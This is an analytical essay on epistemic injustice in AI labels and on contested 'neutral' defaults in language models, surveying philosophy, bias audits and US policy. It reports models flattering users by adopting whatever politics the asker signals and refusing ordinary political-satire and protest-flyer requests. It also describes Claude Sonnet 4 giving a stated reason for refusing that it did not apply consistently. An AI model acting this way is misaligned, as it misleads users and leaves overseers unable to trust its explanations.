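The second step is false of some labels, since "wearing glasses" need not stereotype anyone. But Hull allows for exceptions by saying "almost", and the step is plausible for labels of race, gender and character, which are his main concern.

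The fourth step is weaker. The woman labelled "kleptomaniac" in ImageNet presumably had no trouble making sense of her day at the beach. The label misdescribed her, as in Medina's second kind of case, but it would have affected her standing as a knower only if someone had used it in deciding whether to believe her.

Hull also cites a study of HeartMob, a service for people harassed online. Users whose harassment didn't readily fit its categories tended to report feeling unsupported. They were describing their own experience, and the categories affected how others received what they said. Hull's argument therefore works better for lists that an institution uses to interpret what people tell it, such as complaint forms and diagnoses, than for a research dataset that nobody uses in this way.

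### When a gap is only a gap

A classifier may have no label for a calabash, but the people who drink from one know what it is and can tell others. The missing label makes the classifier less accurate for their homes, but they can still understand and explain their lives. By Fricker's standard, the missing label is a gap in coverage, even if it is missing because nobody consulted them.

*Epistemic Injustice at the Conceptual Level* replies that concepts are the parts from which people build beliefs, so a fault in a concept affects every belief that contains it, while a single false belief may affect no others. A bad category can therefore do more damage than a bad label on one photo. This is a good reason to worry about "addiction" in a medical system, where doctors might adopt the machine's category as their own. It is a weaker reason to worry about the calabash, since a classifier that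 labels it "vase" is unlikely to change what the calabash's owner calls it.

The two gender labels in face analysis are a harder case. Nonbinary people have a concept for themselves and have explained it publicly, so they don't face the kind of gap Wood did. Dotson's contributory injustice is a closer match. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi, 2026) gives a similar example of wilful ignorance, in which designers refuse to extend a dataset despite evidence that it misrepresents people. Whether the ignorance is wilful depends on what the designers knew. Researchers in the 1990s may never have considered whether two labels were enough, while a company that kept only those two after critics published their audits had less excuse.

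Dotson's account seems to imply that developers should start using the missing concept. But software with a third label would still label people without asking them, and Keyes objects to gender recognition of any kind for that reason.

### Conformism and the four generative forms

Other philosophers find the injustice in how machine learning works, regardless of which categories it uses. Miragoli (2024), in *Conformism, Ignorance & Injustice*, calls these systems conformist, meaning they treat information as relevant only because it is statistically dominant. He imagines Irina, a girl who searches Google to understand her feelings for other girls and finds mostly heterosexual and sexualised material. She misses out on knowledge, and Miragoli thinks she also suffers a separate wrong, which he calls zetetic injustice, because the search engine obstructs her inquiry.

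His second case is a botany student who wants to test Indigenous harvesters' claims that some ways of picking sweetgrass improve the crop. A committee rejects the project because scientists believe harvesting damages the plant, and dismisses the harvesters because they are not scientists. Later research proves the harvesters right. Miragoli says the committee would have wronged the student even if the scientists had been right. That seems too strong, because a committee can turn down a project for good scientific reasons without wronging anyone. The clearer wrong is refusing to take the harvesters seriously, which is ordinary testimonial injustice.

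Miragoli accepts that conformism can be harmless, since it can screen out neo-Nazis as easily as a persecuted minority, so he also needs the premise that the dominant material online is prejudiced. His description also fits language models imperfectly, because they predict text from the prompt, and a question phrased in a minority's terms can make rare material likely. Fine-tuning can also change a default, as it did in the OLMo model that named Japan far more often afterward, although the pretraining text was the same.

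Kay and colleagues describe four forms of epistemic injustice specific to generative AI.

| Form | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified testimonial injustice | A model repeats prejudiced claims from its training text | On request, GPT-3.5 wrote that grieving parents from the Parkland school shooting were "crisis actors" |
| Manipulative testimonial injustice | People use a model to fabricate material that discredits a group | Users of the forum 4chan shared ways to make racist memes with Bing Image Creator |
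| Hermeneutical ignorance | A model misrepresents people because it lacks cultural understanding | Midjourney gave people from many cultures and periods the same broad grin |
| Hermeneutical access injustice | A model gives people unequal access to knowledge | GPT-3.5 reported fewer deaths from an airstrike in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language |

The first two examples are not defaults, because users asked for the false stories and the memes. The third is weak evidence, since the prompt included an instruction for everyone to smile.

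The airstrike example does involve a default, because the user specified only the language. GPT-3.5 also gave higher death tolls for Israeli airstrikes when asked in Arabic than when asked in Hebrew. But the people who got the lower figures were using the language of the side that carried out the attack, so they are not obviously the marginalised group. If the lower figures were wrong, the people with the most to lose were those on the other side whose reports of deaths became less believable. Their loss would be a testimonial injustice rather than a problem of access.

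### Mollema and the loss of concepts

Mollema adds a fifth form, generative hermeneutical erasure, in which language models gradually wear away a culture's own concepts. His argument has five steps:

1. Language models learn mainly from Western text, so by default they explain things in Western terms.
2. They therefore leave out concepts that have no Western equivalent, even if they can define them.
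3. People increasingly use these models to learn and to search, and treat the answers as objective.
4. Concepts that the models leave out gradually fall out of use.
5. This loss wrongs a community in its ability to make sense of the world together, especially where colonial rule has already devalued its ideas.

Mollema's example is the Akan people, many of whom live in Ghana. In Akan thought, *okra* gives life to the body, *sunsum* is the activating principle in a person, *mogya* is blood as a person's social nature, and *ntoro* is a spiritual inheritance from the father. In July 2025 he asked ChatGPT four questions, including "What gives life to the body?", and reports that the answers used none of these concepts.

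Four questions to one chatbot are weak evidence for the second step. A better test would be to ask the questions in Twi, an Akan language, or to mention that the user is Ghanaian. Mollema says he is not asking for answers in Akan terms by default, but he doesn't say what default would satisfy him. Another of his examples, the Chinese model DeepSeek's refusal to discuss the artist Ai Weiwei, looks like political censorship, so it doesn't support a claim that Western text crowds out other ideas.

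Mollema considers the objection that cultures share many ideas, since people everywhere reach for an umbrella when it looks like rain. He replies that shared ideas are safe because they are common, and that the ideas lost are those peculiar to one culture. This is a good reply, but it doesn't support the fourth step, on which the argument depends. That step is a prediction about people, and Mollema gives no data on whether anyone has stopped using a concept. The experiment in which GPT-4o's suggestions made Indian writers' texts more like American ones lasted a single session. Akan children can also learn these words from their families.

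The best reply on Mollema's behalf is that inherited concepts have been displaced before. He cites the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu, who described how languages imposed under colonial rule did this. Such losses happen slowly, and proof might come too late to reverse them. Researchers could start now by asking young Ghanaians every few years what the Akan terms mean and whether they use them, then comparing the answers of heavy chatbot users with those of similar people who rarely use chatbots.

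### Whether a machine can be prejudiced

Fricker understands prejudice as a judgement that resists evidence because of some emotional investment. A face classifier has no emotional investments, so it seems unable to commit testimonial injustice.

Miragoli answers by loosening the definition of prejudice to include structural flaws in the sources people rely on. But almost any systematic error affecting a minority then counts as prejudice, and the theory adds little to the ordinary idea of a biased system.

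A better answer is that the people who trust the machine commit the wrong. Kay and colleagues say that testimonial injustice by algorithm requires people to give the algorithm too much credibility. If the parole board had investigated Rodriguez's evidence, he would have suffered no testimonial injustice, even with the same score. Symons and Alvarado add that the wrong doesn't require malice. They cite Fricker's example of a person who distrusts someone after believing a lie about them. The deceived person may be blameless but still does harm.

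However, the board might have trusted COMPAS over any prisoner, whatever his race. Symons and Alvarado accept this and argue that anyone subordinate to an institution with such tools, including university staff, can suffer epistemic injustice. This reasonably extends Fricker's idea, but the wrong then comes from the institution's power over people and need not involve a dominant group's worldview.

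Hermeneutical injustice avoids the objection, because it lies in the concepts a society shares and needs no prejudiced hearer.

The default treatment of dialect in language models matches testimonial injustice more closely than any of these philosophers' machine examples. Models rated a writer as less intelligent when the same content was in African American English. No concept was missing, and the texts differed only in dialect, which marks the speaker's identity. However, the studies measured judgements of character and guilt, and did not directly test whether models rated the speaker's statements as less credible. A direct test would give a model the same alibi in both dialects and ask how likely it is to be true. Even then, the speaker would suffer the injustice only when someone, such as a court or an employer, relied on the answer.

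### What an accuracy audit would miss

Hull holds that epistemic injustice explains what goes wrong in such systems better than procedural unfairness does. In some of his cases, though, a simple accuracy figure is enough to show the problem. One team claimed its software could recognise criminals from photos of their faces. By the team's own later calculation, someone the software flagged had only a 4.39% chance of breaking the law. Hull is right that it is unjust to prefer such a prediction to the person's own word, but the 4.39% figure already shows that nobody should use the software to judge an individual.

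The theory is more useful when the outcome looks good. Symons and Alvarado discuss Chris, a Black boy at a mostly white school in the television comedy *Everybody Hates Chris*. His teacher gives him extra help because she wrongly assumes he comes from a poor, fatherless home. When he tells her he has two parents who own their house, she answers, "Sure you do." An audit of who gets help would show Chris doing well, even though his teacher doesn't believe what he says about his own family.

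People may also adapt to a system in ways that hide its faults. Kay and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which African American users had trouble with voice-controlled devices unless they changed how they spoke. Suppose a device understands 95% of commands in standard English and 80% in African American English. If all of its African American users switch to standard English, the company's records will show 95% for everyone, even though only those users had to change how they speak.

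The theory gives auditors a reason to look for the gap between the dialects, though an accuracy test with recordings of both would find it without the theory. Dotson's term "testimonial smothering" describes speakers who hold back because they expect others not to understand them, so an auditor who takes the idea seriously will also ask users what they have stopped saying.

### Measuring the shortfall

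Quaresmini and colleagues propose to measure such wrongs as the gap between an ideal and an actual condition:

Δ = |*I*\* − *I*|

For testimonial injustice, *I*\* is how reliable a speaker is and *I* is how much credibility the speaker receives. For hermeneutical injustice, *I*\* is the society's shared stock of concepts and *I* is the part that a person can use. The researchers then borrow measures of income inequality to describe how credibility or access is spread across people. One is the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount:

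*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*ν*ᵢ − *ν*ⱼ| / (2*N*²*ν̄*)

Here *ν*ᵢ is the amount that person *i* has, *N* is the number of people and *ν̄* is the average.

Suppose four people report abusive posts to a website and each is right 90% of the time. The site's software gives two of them a credibility of 0.9 and the other two 0.6. The shortfalls are 0, 0, 0.3 and 0.3. Of the 16 ordered pairs in the sum, eight differ by 0.3, so the sum is 2.4. The average credibility is 0.75, so *G* is 2.4 / (2 × 16 × 0.75), or 0.1.

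If the site now lowers the first two people to 0.6 as well, *G* falls to 0, which means perfect equality. Yet nobody has gained, and the average shortfall has doubled from 0.15 to 0.3. An auditor who uses the index therefore has to report the shortfalls too.

The ideal also depends on who sets it. In this example, the 90% comes from a moderator's decisions about which reports were right. If the moderator wrongly rejects a third of the second pair's correct reports, their measured reliability drops from 0.9 to 0.6. That matches the credibility the software gave them, so their shortfall is now 0. The measure can no longer detect the prejudice because the ideal includes it.

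The ideal for hermeneutical injustice has a similar fault. An Akan speaker who can use every concept in the shared stock has no shortfall, even if that stock contains no Akan ideas. The formula for contributory injustice would detect this, because its ideal is a shared stock that includes everything a marginalised group has to offer. But Quaresmini and colleagues also list epistemic appropriation, in which powerful people take a group's ideas without giving credit, so adding those ideas to the shared stock could create a different injustice. They acknowledge that a poorly chosen measure may hide the harm it is meant to find, and that the formula doesn't capture everything that makes these injustices wrong. Chris's extra help is one thing a measure of distribution can overlook.

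*Beyond Distributive Justice* (2026) takes a similar approach to online advertising. It counts two harms: showing a group too little of the information it needs to understand its situation, and showing it the same skewed account too often. Here too, someone must decide how much exposure is enough and which accounts are skewed.

Quaresmini and colleagues tested their indices on a simulated social network of 100 users in two equal groups. Boosting a random half of the users made attention more unequal overall than boosting one group did, but only boosting one group sharply increased the separation between the groups, which an auditor using a single index could have missed.

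They also applied the indices to the users' opinions. One of them, the Atkinson index, put inequality at 0.112 when the platform boosted one group and 0.096 when it did nothing. This index reaches 0 only when everyone holds the same opinion to the same degree. Using it this way treats disagreement as unfairness, and a perfect score would mean the uniformity of thought that Mollema fears.

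## Disputes over what counts as a neutral default

Critics with opposing politics say that language models present one group's outlook as neutral. In *Epistemic Subordination*, the legal scholars Abiri and Towfigh (2026) argue that generative AI makes Western, English-language thinking the default and treats everything else as a deviation. President Trump objected to "ideological biases or social agendas" in AI models in his July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which singles out diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The complaints can be hard to tell apart. Many American conservatives would share Abiri and Towfigh's worry that a religious school using AI will import "secular-Western reasoning".

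Both sides can be right because they compare the same answers with different populations. Suppose a survey asks how acceptable divorce is, from 0 to 10. The world average is 4, the US average is 6, American liberals with degrees average 8, and a model answers 8. The model leans towards the rich West when compared with the world, and towards educated liberals when compared with Americans. In 2023, Santurkar's team used survey data to compare models with groups of Americans, while Atari's team used a different survey to compare them with whole countries.

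Moving the model's answer to 6 would partly satisfy both critics, but on other questions their demands conflict. If the world average on private gun ownership were 2, the US average 5 and the model's answer 3, moving the model towards the US average would take it further from the world average.

Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in models' answers on contentious topics.

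### When the model knows who is asking

Most audits of political slant ask a model fixed questions and place its answers on a left–right scale. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, repeated three such audits on six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The largest used 1,540 questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. Each model was closer to Democrats than to Republicans on between 57% and 63% of the questions, a fairly mild lean, since an even split would be 50%. On the 293 questions that divided the parties most, the figure was between 75% and 82%.

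The researchers then took the 500 most partisan questions and added a sentence in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. The share of answers closer to Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose to 85–93%. On the researchers' measure of distance, the shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left. But a share that starts at 74% can rise by only 26 points. Using the middle of each range, the share moved about 60% of the way to 0% or 100% in each case, so the difference need not mean that the models adapt their answers more for conservatives.

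Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that when a survey question doesn't identify the asker, models assume the asker is an academic and give the answers they expect an academic to want. When asked which answer the unidentified asker was hoping for, the models picked the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time. Saying that the asker was a university researcher barely changed the models' answers, which fits this explanation. However, a model might simply report its own answer as the one the asker wants. The experiment is stronger evidence that the models' political lean depends on the audience than that an imagined academic causes it.

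*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested six systems in 7,500 conversations. Because people seldom announce their party before asking a question, scripted users revealed their politics through small talk, then asked about an issue and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT agreed with whoever was asking, while Google's Gemma took no position with anyone. Grok agreed with conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. Claude took a position 35% of the time with strongly conservative users and almost never with anyone else, though it didn't adopt those users' views.

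GPT and Gemma each applied one rule to everybody, so a developer could call either policy neutral, even though GPT told people with opposite views that they were right. The refusal rates also depend on how Timoneda defined refusal. He included answers that set out both sides without choosing, which many people would consider neutral. Every system adapted to the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so those that held back on abortion were capable of taking sides. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems kept the same position whoever was asking.

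### The developers' own tests

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, each worded five ways, from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". GPT-5 thinking, one of the tested models, graded the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). The grading criteria were personal opinions, one-sided coverage, language that intensified the user's slant, dismissal of the user's view and unjustified refusals. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal questions produced the most biased answers.

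OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use show signs of political bias. That is a share of all responses, including recipes and computer code. If only 1% of responses were about politics, almost 1% of those could show signs of bias and the estimate would still be correct.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested models on 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending a Democratic policy and one for an essay defending its Republican counterpart. A model scored well if it gave both requests the same depth and quality of help. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. In April 2026 Anthropic reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

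Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses, and GPT-5's grades matched its grades on 92% of a sample, so favouritism by the grader probably doesn't explain much. The set-up is a bigger concern, because Anthropic gave Claude standing instructions to be even-handed but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without such instructions. The test also used single requests, so it could not detect the difference Timoneda found in how Claude treats people whose politics it has learned.

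Both companies mainly tested American politics in English. A model could score 100% on Anthropic's test by treating Democrats and Republicans identically while ignoring every position outside the range between the two parties. A good score is therefore better evidence against liberal bias than against Western bias.

### Criticising governments

Outside the United States, the dispute is less about parties than about which governments a model will criticise. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, tested this in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (March 2026). Researchers asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of the places punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US).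 The models refused 34% of requests about the first five places and 14% of requests about the other five. The table gives the refusal rates for eight of the models.

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
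| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The permissive group includes Chile, Japan and Taiwan, so the divide is not simply between Western leaders and the rest. Speech laws also only roughly predict what models refuse. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% of those about the other four permissive places. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer requested against President Erdoğan of Turkey, which is in the restrictive group. With only five places in each group, one unusual case can shift the averages considerably.

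The Oversight Board stresses that its researchers sent the requests from Australia, where the restrictive laws did not apply. But the flyer request began with a statement that there was a protest in the country concerned, so a model could reasonably treat the user as being there and at risk. Models refused to write flyers more often than limericks, which fits that explanation.

Concern for the user cannot explain rules that a model applies selectively. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to write a flyer against Erdoğan, with the explanation that it avoided political figures "regardless of country", but it wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. The Oversight Board could not determine the cause of this difference and warns that a model's stated reasons are unreliable evidence of the cause.

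The same models showed the opposite tendency when asked for opinions. They refused 41% of those requests for both groups. When they did answer, they were more likely to recommend supporting a permissive government, often citing democratic values, and less likely to recommend protesting against a restrictive one, usually because of the danger. A model's opinions can thus favor liberal democracy even if its other responses protect authoritarian rulers from criticism.

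### The US order and the guidance

Under the executive order of July 2025, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires accurate answers that acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires nonpartisan tools that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

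The order names only one dogma, DEI, which it describes as including the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism. Whether employers treat equally qualified applicants differently by race is partly a factual question, so one principle could require a model to report the evidence while another appears to discourage the usual terms for describing it. Trump himself used stronger language, and Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes him as saying that Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models.

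The rule on developers' judgments covers only what they do "intentionally", so a lean that a model picks up from web text without anyone choosing it would seem to comply. A deliberate attempt to correct that lean might break the rule unless the developer disclosed the attempt. The order therefore treats whatever the training text produces as closer to neutral than a developer's attempt to correct it, an assumption that critics of default outputs reject.

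The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending, issued guidance that December. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI". It sets no score that a model must reach. Agencies must ask sellers for a usage policy, a summary of the model, user guides and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask for the model's standing instructions, the results of the seller's own bias tests, and any changes made to comply with foreign rules. Agencies can end a contract if the seller refuses to correct a violation, and under the order the seller would then pay to remove the system.

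Hickok (2026) objects that the guidance lets sellers evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny. The guidance's example of a suitable bias test, pairs of prompts on political topics, is the method Anthropic had published a month earlier. In practice, companies may largely define what counts as neutral in the systems the government buys. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and in a May letter the Department of Energy (2026) applied the guidance to its own purchases. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

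The order says the government should hesitate to regulate AI models in the private market. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, went further in July 2026 when it proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy, partly aimed at state laws such as Colorado's AI act. According to the law firm Steptoe, the FTC treats accuracy as what consumers expect by default and objects to companies secretly training models to produce "ideologically motivated distortions".

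Groups with different politics opposed the statement on similar grounds. A joint comment from the digital rights group EFF and others (2026) argues that the agency would violate the First Amendment by judging which AI outputs are accurate enough. The libertarian Cato Institute objects that officials would decide subjectively what counts as a distortion. On 5 August, after the comment period had closed, Calvert (2026) still described the statement as a proposal in *Chilling Political Dissent*. He called its premise about companies speculative and contrasted it with the refusals the Oversight Board had documented.

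### China's stated default

China's government does not claim to be neutral. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", so developers in China know, at least in general terms, which outlook the state wants.

The rule's effect on models is harder to show. DeepSeek's two models refused about a third of the Oversight Board's requests for criticism of restrictive governments, but so did models from Google and Meta, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused far more. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping. The DeepSeek figures combine five countries, so they don't isolate criticism of China. The researchers also ran the models on American companies' cloud services with the extra filters switched off, so they would have missed any filter that DeepSeek applies to its own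 app. Comparing the same model's answers inside and outside China to questions about Xi and about foreign leaders would test the rule's effect much better.

### Approximating neutrality

Fisher and colleagues argued in 2025 that an AI system cannot be fully politically neutral but that developers can approximate neutrality. The first claim is easy to defend because, as Timoneda points out, anyone who writes rules for political answers must decide which questions have a right answer, whose views deserve consideration and how to treat a user who disagrees. Refusing all political questions still requires a judgment, because someone must first decide which questions count as political.

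The claim that developers can approximate neutrality faces a harder objection, because they first need to know roughly where neutral lies. That depends on which population they measure, and the midpoint between Democrats and Republicans is far from the midpoint of world opinion. A company could therefore move closer to what it calls neutral while only moving closer to the centre of its own country's politics.

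That objection rules out any single neutrality score but not every test. An auditor can check whether a model applies its own rules consistently without deciding where the political centre is. Claude Sonnet 4 failed such a check when it cited a rule about all political figures but did not apply it to Trump. However, a model that defended Nazism and its opponents with equal skill would also be consistent, and almost nobody wants such a model. Developers still have to decide which questions are settled, and people with opposed politics disagree about which ones are.

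### Whether discrimination law can reach a default

Abiri and Towfigh think the problem lies deeper than any answer a model gives. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Developers train models mostly on web text, so the majority's way of knowing becomes the default.
2. Training spreads that default across billions of numerical weights, and nobody can trace or remove it, so it is irreversible.
3. Post-training changes what a model says but not what it knows.
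4. Discrimination law looks for an identifiable practice, such as a diploma requirement, and a model's weights offer none.
5. The law must therefore govern how developers build models, including the training data.

English speakers and Westerners are minorities of the world's population, so training text reflects who publishes online rather than what most people think. The views in it are better described as "dominant" than as "majority" views.

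The evidence also contradicts the claim of irreversibility. Fine-tuning changed which countries the OLMo models favoured, and a single sentence about the asker reversed the partisan lean in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment. Abiri and Towfigh themselves recommend research that changes how developers align finished models. They say that minority communities will never be able to build such systems, yet they praise a design that adds small community-specific models to a large one.

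The essay's figures for language are no stronger as evidence. Its text gives the best models' accuracy as about 70% in English and 40% in languages such as Swahili, while its footnote gives 80.7% for English and 57.0% for Yoruba. Either gap means that speakers of African languages get a worse tool, but doesn't show that the model ranks their forms of knowledge below others. A model can make more mistakes in Yoruba without preferring Western ideas.

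The legal step is also too broad. An employer who uses a model to rank applicants has adopted an identifiable practice, and a court can compare selection rates across groups without inspecting the model's weights. Since 1991, US employment law has allowed courts to treat a decision process as one practice when its parts cannot be separated. As the essay notes, New York City already requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

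The argument is much stronger where nobody makes a decision about anyone. Discrimination law mostly concerns what people are given or denied, such as jobs or housing, so it has little bearing when a pupil asks a chatbot what a person is and gets only a secular Western answer. That gap would remain even if engineers could trace every weight in the model. Rules on training data might fill it, but officials would then have to decide which forms of knowledge a model should learn and in what proportions. That would give the state more control over the default than either the US purchasing guidance or the FTC's proposal.

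## Ways to change categories and defaults

Under current law, developers can change how people and texts are labeled, how a model fills in what a user leaves out, and who decides both.

### Changing the labels

Deleting a bad category, as ImageNet's makers did with most of their labels for people, does nothing for those whom the remaining labels fit badly. One alternative is to let people describe themselves. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people to state their ethnicity and religion in their own words, because no fixed list covers how people identify around the world. The researchers then sorted the answers by hand into broader groups for their statistics. Self-description therefore postpones the choice of categories rather than removing it, although anyone who keeps the original answers can sort them again differently. Self-description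 also requires asking the people being described, so it can't fix software that labels strangers' faces.

A classifier that scores each label independently can assign several at once, which suits people of mixed descent. But there are soon too many combinations for the data to cover. Five labels give 31 possible combinations. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) met a similar problem when it divided survey respondents from three countries by country, sex, age and education. It dropped nine of the 72 resulting groups because they had fewer than ten people each. Adding social class would have made 360 groups.

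A classifier can also abstain when no label is probable enough. Clarifai's classifier would then have given no gender label to the woman it scored almost equally as female and male. But confidence tends to be lowest for the people the training data covers worst, so they may get no label where others get a correct one.

For disputed labels such as "toxic", developers can keep every annotator's judgement instead of the majority's. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe a "jury" method, in which a program learns to predict each annotator's ratings separately. The developer then chooses whose predicted ratings count and combines them with a formula such as

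*w* = [(1/*n*) Σᵢ *j*ᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

Here *j*ᵢ is juror *i*'s rating, *n* is the number of jurors, and α sets how much weight the unhappiest jurors get. At α = 0 the result is the ordinary average. At α = 1 a separate formula gives the geometric mean. As α grows, the result approaches the lowest rating.

Suppose five jurors rate two moderation rules from 0 to 1. Four give rule X 0.9 and the fifth gives it 0.1. All five give rule Y 0.6. Rule X wins a majority vote and has the higher average, 0.74 to 0.60. At α = 1, rule Y wins 0.60 to 0.58, and at very high values of α it wins 0.6 to 0.1.

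The formula doesn't measure whether the fifth juror deserves the extra weight, so the choice of jurors matters at least as much as the choice of α. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that modeling each juror may take a lot of data. Grouping jurors by nationality or another trait takes less data, but it again relies on the assumption that members of a group agree, and the annotators who judged reclaimed slurs mostly didn't agree with each other.

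### Asking, or stating the assumption

When someone asks about unemployment insurance without naming a country, a chatbot can ask where they live, answer for the United States and say so in the first line, or compare several countries. Asking should give the most useful answer, but it adds a step for everyone, including users the default would have suited. Stating the assumption takes a few words and lets a Canadian see that the answer doesn't apply, though they still have to ask again. A comparison gives more people some help but makes the reply longer.

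Lockwood (2026) argues in *Equity Bias* that developers should make a system's standpoint visible and open to challenge, because no system can be neutral. This is easier for some defaults than others. A chatbot can write "assuming you live in the US", but a model that draws a tree without roots would first have to detect that leaving out the roots was an assumption.

### One question, three kinds of pluralism

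Sorensen and colleagues define three ways for a model to reflect more than one outlook. Suppose a user writes, "My father can no longer live alone. Where should he live?" In a survey of the user's country, 70% of people say that such a parent should live with his children, 25% say at home with paid help, and 5% say in a care home.

An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. Here the model would probably set out all three arrangements with the reasons for each. But if the developer required 10% support, the model would omit the care home, although it might be an ordinary choice in a neighboring country.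 With a very low threshold, the model could present a fringe view as a serious rival to a well-supported one.

A *steerably pluralistic* model answers from whatever perspective it is given. If a user says their family follows Confucian teaching, the model reasons from a child's duties to a parent. The developer must decide which perspectives to allow, and a broad label such as "Confucian" may produce a stereotype.

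A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as the population does. Of every 100 users who ask, about 70 would hear that the father should live with his children, 25 that he should have paid help and 5 that he should move to a care home. This works for simulating a survey but is a poor way to give advice, because each user gets one answer by chance. A low temperature would also remove most of the variety. At 0.1, odds of 70 to 25 become about 30,000 to 1, so practically every user would get the majority's answer.

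Post-training may make this third kind harder to achieve. Sorensen and colleagues compared pretrained and post-trained versions of several models, all now old, with survey answers from Japan, the United States and Germany. They measured the distance between the distributions of answers, with 0 meaning identical. The post-trained version was further from people's answers in every comparison on this survey. For Gemma 7B and Japan, the distance rose from 0.33 to 0.51. However, pretrained models also give more scattered answers, which can look closer to those of a divided public even if the model has learned nothing about that public.

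*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most chatbots already have some Overton pluralism, since long replies usually include a few perspectives. Those perspectives may all come from one culture. To widen the range, one design has several models, each trained on a different community's text, contribute to an answer that another model summarises. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes training a single small model to give several views, which would be simpler to run.

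### Telling a model which country to answer for

The easiest way to steer a model is to add a sentence to the prompt. Tao and colleagues repeated their ten survey questions with the instruction to answer as an average person born and living in a given country. The answers moved closer to that country's on the cultural map for 71.0% of countries and territories with GPT-4o, 77.6% with GPT-4 and 81.3% with GPT-4-turbo. GPT-4o's average distance from the countries' own positions fell from 2.42 to 1.57.

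Those percentages count any improvement, however small. GPT-3 improved for 80.4% of countries, nearly as many as GPT-4-turbo, but its average distance only fell from 2.39 to 2.11. The match also got much worse for some countries, which the averages don't show. When GPT-4o was told to answer as someone from each country, its distance from Jordan dropped from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43 and its distance from Taiwan rose from 2.40 to 3.94.

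In a later test of eight models, including GPT-5, country prompts also moved seven closer to the intended culture, though the models had trouble with Japan and China (Luther and Brown 2025, *The American Ghost in the Machine*). Eren and Cook (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, used a program to search for better prompts, and the prompts it found often worked better than those written by hand.

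The wording of the prompt makes a large difference. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models in 13 combinations of language and country. They compared four prompts: only a translation of the question, a statement of the user's country, an instruction to answer as if the model came from that country, and a request to predict how someone from there would answer. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the answers to the survey results, compared with asking in English without naming a country. Distance is measured from 0 to 1, and a negative number in the table means the answers moved further away.

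| Model | Translation only | User's country | Role-play | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The starting distances were between 0.31 and 0.37, so asking for a prediction reduced the distance by about a fifth for GPT-5.4 and Gemini but by only 6% for Claude. Gemini also failed to give a usable answer to 21% of the prediction questions. Some of the remaining distance was unavoidable because the study compared each model's single answer with the answers of a whole population. For example, if people split evenly between yes and no, either answer is 0.5 away.

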